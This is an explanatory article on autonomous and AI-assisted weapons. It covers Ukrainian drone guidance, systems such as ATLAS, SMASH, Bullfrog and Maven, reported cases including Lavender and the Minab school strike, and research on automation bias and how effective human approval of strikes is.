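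Human approval is nevertheless likely to disappear sooner in attacks on Shahed drones than in attacks on people or vehicles. A Shahed has no crew to surrender or be wounded, and it may hit an apartment block if nobody stops it. The sky contains fewer harmless objects than a road does, and a Shahed's speed and course help to identify it. Mass raids also leave less time for each decision, which is one of Fedorov's arguments for the technology, according to prm.ua. Small Wars Journal reports that Kokhanovskyy's planned battery of 64 interceptors would need a person only at the last step.

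The case is weaker near an airfield, where the target could be a light aircraft with people inside, and along routes that Ukraine's own long-range drones use, because they may look much like enemy ones. An interceptor that misses can also fall on the town it was defending. Ukraine also relieves pilots near the front by using long-range remote control, which keeps a person in charge but depends on a working connection. UNN's *Ukraine is the first to systematically implement long-range remote control* reports Fedorov's claim that pilots have shot down targets from hundreds and thousands of kilometres away.

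### The military case and its critics

Ukraine has good reasons to automate because it is short of soldiers and its pilots face constant jamming. Guidance helps even beginners, since soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. It can also save money. At illustrative prices, a plain $500 drone that hits 15% of the time costs about $3,300 per hit. If guidance adds $100 and raises the hit rate to 75%, each hit costs $800.

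But nearly all these gains are also available when a pilot marks the target. Area search adds most when the pilot cannot see the target before the link fails, such as when jamming covers a wide area or the target is far behind the front. No public figures show how often such drones hit the right target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 km on its own could make an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. If its estimated position were off by 1% of that distance, it would start its search 2 km from the intended place.

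Supporters reply that a commander can limit the search to the strip along the front where drones attack almost anything that moves and few civilians remain. That reduces the danger to civilians, but it protects friendly soldiers much less because both armies use some of the same Soviet-designed vehicles.

Surrender is a harder problem for drones that search an area for targets. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, doubts that autonomous weapons can distinguish a soldier who is fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian ground robots, and a person watching through a robot's camera can accept the surrender, but an unlinked drone that attacks every person it recognises has no operator watching who could do so.

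A drone that selects its own target may hit someone who is trying to surrender. An artillery shell may too, but a gunner usually fires at a place where somebody has just seen the enemy, while a drone may select its target many minutes after launch. Restricting these drones to vehicles would reduce the risk, though a vehicle's crew may also be trying to surrender. If a pilot marks the target, the pilot can check for signs of surrender until the link fails, which may be only seconds before impact.

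The technology is also cheap enough to spread. Human rights groups fear that terrorists or repressive police forces could program a swarm to attack everyone wearing a particular colour or carrying a poster. Ukrainian developers reply that Russia is building similar weapons anyway, and that encryption makes their software slower to copy. Russia's programme is a strong argument against Ukraine alone giving up onboard guidance, but encryption cannot stop others training their own software on open-source models, as Ukrainian companies do.

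Ukraine is also sharing data for building such software. Its defence ministry has a library of more than five million annotated battlefield videos, including footage of people running or hiding as drones close in. In 2026 it opened the data to companies from allied countries for training AI models, on condition that Ukraine receives the resulting models.

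## Weapons that aim themselves but wait for a person to fire

SMASH, a rifle sight made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, is one of several systems in which software tracks the target and calculates the aim but a person still approves each shot. The soldier marks a target and holds down the trigger, and a computer times the shot.

Armies still require a person to approve the shot mainly because the targets may include people, civilians may be nearby, the operator usually has time to look, and the operator is either beside the weapon or has a working link to it. These reasons are weaker for a gun turret that shoots at small drones, although a crew can point the same turret at people.

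| System | What the person does for each shot | Where the approval sits | Fully automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS (aid for armoured vehicles) | Chooses a target and fires | Palm switch that holds back the firing pin, in the 2019 design | None, though a motor could press the switch |
| SMASH (rifle sight) | Marks a target and holds the trigger | The trigger, with a computer timing the release | None known for the hand-held sight |
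| SGR-A1 (sentry gun) | Decides remotely whether to fire | Not public | Disputed |
| Super aEgis II (sentry gun) | Unlocks the gun and fires | Software settings | Yes |
| Bullfrog (counter-drone turret) | Presses a button | Control panel and software | Possible, according to the maker |
| US uncrewed combat aircraft | Sends an order to release the weapon | Radio link and onboard software | None announced |

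### ATLAS and the palm switch

ATLAS is an experimental US Army system that searches infrared video for possible targets and shows them to the crew of an armoured vehicle. The second A in its name stood for "Automated" in 2019 and "Aided" by 2020. A reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) tried it at a range in Maryland. The screen showed close-up pictures of the targets the software proposed, which were dummy infantry, dummy vehicles and a real pick-up truck. When he tapped a picture, an unmanned turret turned its 50 mm gun towards that target. The system also chose the ammunition, either a burst of exploding shells for infantry or one armour-piercing round for a vehicle. The Army had not enabled the button that fires the gun.

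In an Abrams tank without ATLAS, the commander finds a target, and the gunner then centres it in the sight, selects the gun and ammunition, measures the range and fires. In a short official video, *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)* (Thompson, 2020), the Army claims that ATLAS lets a crew engage three targets in the time it normally takes to engage one. The video's caption gives no trial data, and the gain would shrink if gunners took longer to check what the software had found.

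In Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019), Army engineers said that a soldier must press a palm switch before the firing pin can reach the round. The crew can also turn ATLAS off, add or delete targets on its list, and look through the gunsight before firing. Don Reago, who directed the Army's night-vision laboratory, said that the software might report a person who appears to be carrying a weapon, but the soldier would judge whether that person was hostile. Ryan McCarthy, then the Army's undersecretary, supported keeping a human in the loop "because a human can understand context".

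According to the 2020 article, ATLAS could be even faster without a gunner. Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit this, though an ATLAS that fired by itself would probably need extra review by senior officials. The article's claim that US policy would have to change first is the common misreading of the directive.

The Drive's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* reports that the tank commander still chose the target and the ammunition when the Army tested ATLAS on an Abrams in November 2022. Progress since then looks slow. In Army experiments in 2025, another recognition aid identified one target, and the division commander hoped it would learn to tell several apart, according to Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025). The Army centre that helped develop ATLAS has since adapted its recognition software to drones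 and plans a flight test in Arizona, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*.

### One shot with SMASH

The shooter puts the crosshairs on a target and presses a button on the rifle's handguard. The computer finds the object in the camera image, draws a box around it, and locks on when the shooter releases the button. The shooter then holds the trigger down, and a special pistol grip delays the shot until the sight lines up correctly, as a company representative demonstrated for *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army’s Next-Gen Squad Weapon* (2020).

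Hitting a moving target requires aiming ahead of it. A bullet that averages 800 metres per second takes an eighth of a second to cover 100 metres, and a drone crossing at 7 metres per second moves 0.9 metres in that time. The shooter's hands sway, so the barrel points at the correct spot only for brief moments, and the computer waits for one of these moments. Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2026) claims a range of 300 metres against ground targets and 100 metres against small drones, both in daylight.

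The principle is older than SMASH. In Scientific American's *Now you're a sharpshooter*, a reporter trying a TrackingPoint hunting rifle tagged a target and held the trigger, which released by itself when the crosshairs reached the tag.

Smart Shooter's computer can only delay or withhold a shot that the shooter has already ordered, at a target that the shooter has marked. If the design works as described, letting go of the trigger before the release cancels the shot. The person therefore fires, and the computer times the shot, which would otherwise depend on a marksman's training. Smart Shooter's advertising calls this timing the "split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire". The US definitions also lead to the conclusion that the person fires, because the shooter has selected the target.

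The delay still matters when a gunman hides behind a hostage, a case the company itself advertises. If the computer waits half a second for the right aim, a hostage moving at 2 metres per second covers a metre in that time. The shooter needs about a quarter of a second to react and release the trigger. The computer can track the gunman accurately without detecting that someone else has moved into the line of fire. An ordinary rifle fires much sooner after the shooter decides to shoot, although a shooter under stress may also miss and hit the hostage.

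The US Army ordered more of the SMASH 2000L, a lighter model, in October 2023 (Wasserbly, 2023). A fully automatic mode would make little sense on a rifle that a soldier has to hold and point. Smart Shooter also sells a 15 kg version for light vehicles, including uncrewed ones, according to its *It's not a standard rifle Optic*. On a motorised mount, a computer can turn the gun as well as time the shot, and a remote operator's trigger only sends an electrical signal, so removing the person would mostly require a software change.

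### Sentry guns on borders

South Korea's SGR-A1 is a gun with cameras that Samsung Techwin developed to guard the border with North Korea. Published studies describe a mode in which it fires automatically. A company spokesman denied this in 2010, saying the gun could watch automatically but could not fire automatically at people or objects it detected. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the gun's software or the army's orders.

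DoDaam, the maker of a second South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, has been more open. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" and a range for detecting people of up to 3 km by day and 2.2 km at night. SIPRI's 2017 survey reported that the first version could fire by itself, and that DoDaam added safeguards, including a password to unlock the gun, after customers worried about mistakes. But StrategyPage (2020) reported that the company could modify most of the safety features at a customer's request to let software control the firing, and that it was unclear whether the gun had ever shot anyone in that mode.

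An army has little need for the automatic mode's speed here. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second needs more than half an hour to cover 3 km. In that time, an operator can zoom in, call out a warning or send a patrol. A heat image does not show whether the person is a soldier, a farmer or a defector. The risk of jamming is also a weak reason to use the automatic mode, because the Super aEgis II's standard control connection is a cable.

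Israel has used remote gun turrets along the Gaza fence since about 2008. According to Human Rights Watch's 2012 report, soldiers in a distant operations room look at the images and decide whether to fire. An Israeli commander had earlier said only that a person would have to stay in the loop at first. Requiring a person's approval protects civilians, such as farmers and protesters, who approach the fence, but it also makes the guns dependent on their communications. When Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, its drones struck communications towers and remote guns along the border.

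### Turrets that shoot at drones

The Bullfrog, made by the American company Allen Control Systems, is a motorised mount that uses cameras and computer vision to aim a machine gun at small drones. A person presses a button to fire, and the company said humans remain in full control (Mathews (2025), in *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round*). The US Marine Corps has since chosen it for a light air-defence vehicle under a $6.2 million prototype contract. TechSpot reports that the company's footage shows the turret switching from drones to ground targets, with no visible software safeguard against targeting people.

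The company has described the system differently to other audiences. Its chief strategy officer called it "fully autonomous-capable" and said the company was waiting for the government to determine its needs, according to Futurism's *Computer Vision Murder*. Sengupta's report on a sale to two foreign armed forces, *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, calls the turret fully autonomous with a human "on the loop", which would mean a supervised automatic mode. Sengupta may have used the phrase loosely, or the turret may have a mode that American forces do not use.

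The interest in automatic fire comes from how little time an operator has to approve each shot. The Defense Innovation Unit's *CUAS Close-In Kinetic Defeat Enhancement*, a Pentagon call for proposals that closed in May 2026, asks for recognition software on the Army's standard remote gun mount, known as CROWS. The software should detect a drone at about 600 metres, and the gun must be able to engage it no closer than about 100 metres. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers those 500 metres in about 17 seconds. That is enough time for one operator to check one drone, but if five arrive together, the operator has little more than 3 seconds for each, including the time the gun takes to fire.

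A small drone carries nobody, and the crew may die if the shot comes late, which favours automatic fire, as with a ship's gun. But there are still reasons to require approval, since the drone might belong to a neighbouring unit, and if the turret is in a town, stray bullets could hit people. A 7.62 mm machine gun like the Bullfrog's has an effective range of 800 metres against drones, but its bullets can travel more than 3 km.

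The same call for proposals lists vehicles and "man-sized targets" as a second priority after drones. It also requires "human-in-the-loop functionality", so the turret must have a mode with human approval, but the call does not rule out a mode without it. In *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability*, Barth (2026) describes Army tests in which a CROWS mount with new fire-control software shot down drones from a moving vehicle, but does not explain who approved the shots. A photograph with the article shows a soldier in Texas in May 2026 using another CROWS to watch for people crossing the border illegally. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a Pentagon memorandum of September 2026 speeds up approval of counter-drone equipment without changing the rules on its use. These turrets may reach units sooner as a result.

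A commander could try to separate the two uses by allowing automatic fire only when the gun points well above the horizon. With a limit of 10 degrees, a turret on flat ground could not fire automatically at a drone 200 metres away unless the drone was more than 35 metres up, and attackers would soon learn to fly lower. A fixed mechanical stop would also conflict with the Pentagon's requirement that guns on new turrets be able to point anywhere from 10 degrees below the horizontal to straight up.

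### Uncrewed aircraft flying with crewed fighters

In 2023 the US Air Force and DARPA let machine-learning software fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and nobody fired a weapon, so the flights tested manoeuvring but did not settle who would authorise a shot.

Weapon tests on uncrewed jets followed within about two years. On 28 November 2025 the Turkish Kizilelma shot down an aerial target with a missile fired from beyond visual range, according to its maker, Baykar. Ten days later Boeing's Australian-developed MQ-28A destroyed a drone with an AIM-120, as FlightGlobal's *From Avalon to Dubai, CCAs steal the spotlight* reports. CCA stands for collaborative combat aircraft, the US Air Force's name for uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters.

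The Air Force's own first shot came in July 2026, when an Anduril YFQ-44A launched an inert AIM-120 at a "digital target" over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). In November the General Atomics YFQ-42A did the same from an internal weapons bay. The service plans to buy more than 150 first-generation aircraft before the end of the decade, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). Firing at a simulated target lets engineers check the data link and the missile's release, but it doesn't test whether the software can tell a fighter from an airliner.

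In the July test, the aircraft's software searched for the target, locked on and computed an intercept course. A person on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer then released the missile (New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*). The official announcement, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), says the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes a general saying the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

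Both statements are true if the pilot approves one target and the aircraft does the rest. The second would also be true if the pilot set a zone and a type of target and let the aircraft choose within them, which would be a supervised automatic mode. The explicit promise makes the first reading more likely. Air Force officers were already describing the human role in both ways in 2022. One spoke of a human "in or on the loop", and Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel said a person would consent to each weapons release. DefenseScoop (2022) reported that Kunkel imagined a pilot sorting possible targets with a command such as "live, live, die".

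A pilot would often have time for that. Two groups of aircraft approaching each other at a combined 600 metres per second take 67 seconds to close from 80 km to 40 km. But Aerospace America describes one operator managing several CCAs through broad commands. With four CCAs and eight possible targets, the pilot has about 8 seconds for each target, while also flying a fighter. In a July 2025 exercise, F-16 and F-15 pilots each controlled two uncrewed XQ-58As, according to Army Recognition.

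The Air Force promises that the operator keeps command "at all times", but an enemy can prevent this by jamming the link. In its announcement, the Air Force does not say whether the aircraft must then hold its fire. Even with a perfect link, the pilot's control over the missile may end soon after launch, as it may with an AIM-120 fired from a crewed fighter.

### Is a removable approval step a safeguard?

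Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected to ATLAS in 2019, arguing that the Army could easily remove the approval step and that this made the system "lethal autonomy in all but name". He is right that finding the target and aiming the gun are harder to automate than pulling the trigger.

But requiring a person to fire is still a safeguard while the requirement is in place, even though it can be removed. A gunner who sees a lorry driver where the software has marked a soldier can decide not to fire. Russell's point is stronger as a warning about the future, when an army under pressure may want to save the seconds that a human decision takes.

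How easily the approval step can be removed depends on how it is built. To bypass the palm switch in ATLAS, somebody would have to fit a motor in every vehicle, and an inspector could find it. If approval is a software setting, one update could remove it from a whole fleet of turrets without any visible change. The makers of Anura, a voice-control program planned for Abrams tanks and the Army's new XM30 infantry vehicle, went further and gave their software no control over the gun. According to Centrum.cz's *Řekneš a tank poslechne*, they explained that radios, sensors and displays are easy to verify and certify for safety, but firing is not.

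A complete ban on automatic fire from counter-drone turrets may not last, because crews facing several drones at once have good reason to want automatic fire. A lock like the launch key on an Aegis ship would be a reasonable compromise. A person would have to approve every shot until an officer turned the key, and a separate circuit that no software update could alter would enforce this. Once the key was turned, the turret could still mistake a person for a target, so the officer would have to know who was within range.

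## How much human approval and supervision catch

A palm switch or a launch key ensures that a person takes part in an attack, but the person may still approve a mistake. In experiments, people who receive a computer's advice often stop looking for evidence against it. Reports from Gaza and Iran describe officers approving targets in seconds, or relying on the same faulty records as the software. People also attack the wrong targets without any software, so it is useful to compare the errors a person stops with those the person adds.

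### Maven Smart System

Many American headquarters now find targets and assign weapons to them with one program, the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. The system can combine satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents. Recognition software puts a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. When a user selects a target, the system ranks the aircraft and launchers that could hit it by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

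A person makes at least two decisions, first whether the system has labeled the target correctly and later whether to strike it. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which soldiers confirmed that an object in a satellite image was a tank before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

The system also uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A lawyer reviewing the draft needs to check its facts against another source, because the draft can repeat an error in the target record.

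*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 soldiers using Maven did targeting work that took 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The aim is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. If 20 people split those decisions equally, with one person handling each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting with no loss of rigour, but it gives evidence about speed and staffing, not mistakes.

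Even a correct detection can lead to a disputed attack. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander still had to judge, in the middle of a raid, whether the men inside were a threat.

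### Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed claims about hurried approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call described a targeting system called Gospel, which marks buildings, and another called Lavender, which marks people. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such systems spoke to the reporter Yuval Abraham about Lavender, according to Common Dreams.

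According to +972, Lavender uses surveillance data on Gaza's residents, such as whom they contact and how often they change phones, to score how closely each person resembles known militants. Officers set the score above which a person becomes a target. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, cites the Guardian's figure of 37,000 people marked as potential targets.

When the Israeli army used the AI system Lavender to select bombing targets in Gaza, an officer approved each bombing. One source said that he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man, and that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp". Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel’s Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), which quotes an investigation of the system, adds that early in the war the army did not require officers to examine the underlying intelligence. The army reportedly knew that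 the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked in error, though nobody has published how many of them Israel attacked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Checking a target's sex can catch a mistake only when the software has marked a woman or a girl, so it would miss a man with only a loose connection to a militant group, which is one of the errors the sources described.

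The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify terrorists. It calls the computer's output advisory and says that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover notes that the military did not deny Lavender's existence. The six officers had first-hand knowledge, but they are anonymous, and outsiders have no approval records to check their account against. The military's claim that people make the key decisions would be formally true even if an officer approved a name after 20 seconds.

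Gospel, also called Habsora, generates targets "almost automatically", according to +972 reporting cited in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. A third system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerts the military when a person on Lavender's list comes home, often to a family. An officer who approved the name earlier could not have known who would be in the house at the time of the alert, so the attack needs a second check then.

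### The Iran war and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces using Maven hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS says was possible before the system existed. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent checking each target, because staff had prepared lists in advance and many people could work at once. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

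The strikes that day also hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The attack killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of mid-October, the Pentagon had not released its inquiry report, so the public knows the findings only from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters, mainly at Bloomberg.

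According to these officials, investigators found that flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as military. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that an analyst noted changes there in 2019, but in a system not connected to that database. Satellite images showed dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

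The order for a massive opening assault also shortened the time for checks. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that staff cut the time for much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that no one from the teams that work to limit civilian harm reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

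CNN's sources gave a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the targeting platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Staff may have relied on Maven for a warning that never came, or dismissed warnings that did come, or both at different stages. The distinction matters for any remedy because a better alert does not help if people ignore it.

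None of this reporting establishes that an AI system chose the school by itself. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked whether a human had verified the target. A yes would mean little without knowing what the person checked the target against, because rechecking the outdated record would only have repeated the mistake. A person quoted by The Intercept (2026) said proper verification means corroborating the target with other intelligence and examining it, and any civilians nearby, as close to real time as possible.

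### Automation bias, vigilance and skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for information that contradicts it. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, described the danger it poses to military decisions in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that time pressure makes the bias worse and that no decision aid is perfectly reliable when conditions keep changing. She recommended automating routine work while keeping the operator active in the decision.

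Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how a computer aid affects people's decisions in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students performed a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

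These percentages do not apply to officers who know that lives are at stake. But in a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in both experts and novices and concluded that instructions and training do not prevent it.

People also find it hard to watch for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

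If reviewers of target proposals behaved the same way, they would catch a smaller share of errors as the software became more accurate. Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals and half are wrong. Reviewers who miss 7% of the errors let 35 through. If only ten proposals are wrong and reviewers miss 30% of those errors, three get through. The more accurate software is still much safer overall, but reviewers catch 70% of its errors instead of 93%.

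Operators of automated systems gradually lose skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who step in only when a machine fails get little practice, although the cases left to them are the hardest. Patriot officers had the same problem after years of training mainly against ballistic missiles.

### Experiments on military decisions

The number of weapons a person supervises also affects how well that person decides. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. Each participant controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Those with 16 did worse on three performance measures and were less aware of the situation. The researchers suggested that performance declines markedly once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. That limit would be useful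 for staffing a control room, but the experiment did not test whether operators noticed unlawful targets.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested trust in AI advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a study of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those with the most. A short course that teaches soldiers what AI can do may therefore increase their trust in it faster than their ability to judge it.

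*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used the same approach to compare cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Respondents classified ten aircraft by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After each first answer, they received a right or wrong recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, with a description of how extensively the adviser had been tested and trained. This design can distinguish deference to machines from deference to any adviser. The distinction matters in a command post because replacing the software with another officer's opinion would reduce only deference to machines.

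In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven user sees the yellow box first. The participants also had the aircraft's features in front of them and were not under attack, so the experiments may understate how strongly a recommendation influences people under pressure.

### What training changed for Patriot crews

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent decades working on the Patriot air defense system, argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, because the crew has no basis for overruling it. In his view, armies are wrong to think that automation lets them train operators less. Supervising the system takes more training than following its prompts by drill, because a supervisor has to understand the air situation, the computer's logic and the ways it can fail.

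He criticised Patriot training for rewarding fast, correct performance of drills and leaving little room for judgement. If every track labelled as a missile in an exercise is a missile, crews learn to trust the label. To practise refusing a shot, they need exercises with false tracks, broken IFF and friendly aircraft that resemble missiles. They also need time in the job to build expertise, but the Army's regular rotation of soldiers limits that time.

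Hawley kept seeing similar errors in tests even after the Army changed its training in response to the losses of 2003. His account is one expert's observation over many years, and he gives no measured reduction in wrongful engagements. It is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding if training helps mainly by giving people the knowledge to find a contradiction but does little to stop them trusting a computer when they see none.

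### What makes a human check effective

A simple model separates the conditions for an effective check. Suppose the person reviews a set of wrong proposals. The share that the person stops is

errors stopped = I × N × R,

where I is the share of errors that the available information could expose, N is the chance that the person notices such an error, and R is the chance that noticing it leads to a refusal that stops the attack. Time and an understanding of the system's limits raise N, and authority to refuse raises R. The values below are invented.

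| Situation | I | N | R | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh image, enough time, refusals respected | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 61% |
| Same, but only seconds to look | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 15% |
| Enough time, but only the software's own record | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 8% |
| Fresh image and enough time, but refusals discouraged | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 19% |

Because the terms multiply, a low value for one can cancel out high values for the others. Doubling the review time helps little if the approver sees only the software's own record. That may have happened with the school in Minab, where the approver would have needed a recent image or the 2019 analyst's note to catch the error. In the account of Lavender, both I and N were low, since officers had 20 seconds and used them for a check that could expose few errors.

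Understanding the system also means knowing when it is likely to fail. The Gettysburg's sailors did not know when their IFF was likely to fail. A confidence score can itself be wrong.

A junior officer with formal authority to refuse a strike may still hesitate to use it. If a commander has ordered 1,000 strikes in a day, each refusal delays the plan, and the officer has to justify it. A headquarters could reduce this pressure by requiring a reason for each approval and letting any reviewer put a target on hold without explaining why. It would also need a deadline for resolving holds, or urgent defensive shots would come too late.

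### Per-shot approval and supervised automatic modes

Under per-shot approval, the typical failure from automation bias is that the operator accepts a wrong recommendation. In a supervised automatic mode, the weapon fires unless the supervisor acts, so it fires whether the supervisor agrees or is distracted, confused or asleep.

If an operator doesn't respond in time, a system that requires approval for each shot holds its fire. This protects a misidentified airliner but may let a missile hit the ship. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it, so a late response leaves the ship defended but may result in the airliner being shot down. A commander should therefore choose the default based on how likely and how harmful each error is, and should not assume that having a sailor supervise the automatic mode makes it equivalent to per-shot approval.

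A supervisor may also have almost no practice at intervening. If an automatic system wrongly starts an engagement once every 1,000 hours, a sailor who stands one four-hour watch a day would see this about once every eight months. The sailor would then have about 19 seconds, between a Phalanx gun's lock and its first shot, to recognise the error. Such supervision is useful mainly against problems that develop slowly, such as a helicopter approaching the ship or a failing sensor, because the crew can switch off automatic mode before anything is in range.

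Per-shot approval works best when the person has minutes to decide, as at a border or in a planned strike, and has a source of information that the software did not use. When the person has only a few seconds, approval works little better than supervision.

### When a machine may do better

People make the same kinds of mistake without targeting software. In August 2009 Ray Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan that had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) concedes that AI that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

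A machine applies the same rule to the hundredth track as to the first, and it does not tire after 20 hours or fear for its life. Human analysts also made mistakes in the tests that compared them with Maven. When the task is to tell a mortar shell from a helicopter by its flight path, a person who overrules the software may well cause more errors than they prevent.

Ramos still wants a person to decide whether to kill in ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and he argues that telling which requires an understanding of context that current software lacks. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitudes and the open ocean. So the practical disagreement is narrower than it often sounds, and centres on places where the targets are people or civilians are nearby.

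His experience also weakens the case for relying on human approval alone, because every source he consulted agreed and was wrong. Software could help by searching for reasons not to fire. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that can search for signs of civilians near a target, which the user then confirms or rejects. After the Minab strike, Palantir also added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence for facts that would rule out a target. According to Zee News, a person familiar with the matter said the new functions had already found some anomalies.

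If a person misses 20% of errors and software that warns of civilians independently misses 20%, only 4% get past both. Adding the software helps much less when both rely on the same old database. Reviewers may also wrongly treat the absence of a warning as evidence that no civilians are there, as the students did with their flying aid. The software should therefore be able to stop an attack, but the absence of a warning should not count towards approving one.

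### The missing evidence

A fair test would give the same cases to people alone, software alone and people with software, under the time pressure and fatigue of real operations. The researchers would need to know what each target actually was and to count missed threats as well as wrongful attacks. They should also vary whether people decide before or after seeing the software's answer, since the order may affect which errors they catch.

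Such a trial would have to be large if errors are rare. To show by the usual statistical standards that a new arrangement halves wrongful attacks from one in 1,000 decisions to one in 2,000, researchers would need about 47,000 decisions under each arrangement. They could reduce that number by adding artificial errors, but people notice frequent errors more readily than rare ones, so the test would probably overstate how well people catch errors in practice.

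Records from real operations would avoid this problem. For each proposal, they would have to include what the software displayed, what else the person consulted, how long the decision took, whether the person refused and what investigators later found at the site. Refusals matter most because public inquiries rarely cover them.

The United States may not record whether it used AI in a particular strike, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. In 2024 an official at Central Command publicly linked several air strikes to Maven, apparently for the first time. The Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had caused one civilian casualty. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Without the record of his case, nobody outside the military can tell whether the software made a mistake, a person missed a mistake, or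 both correctly identified a military target and al-Rawi was nearby.

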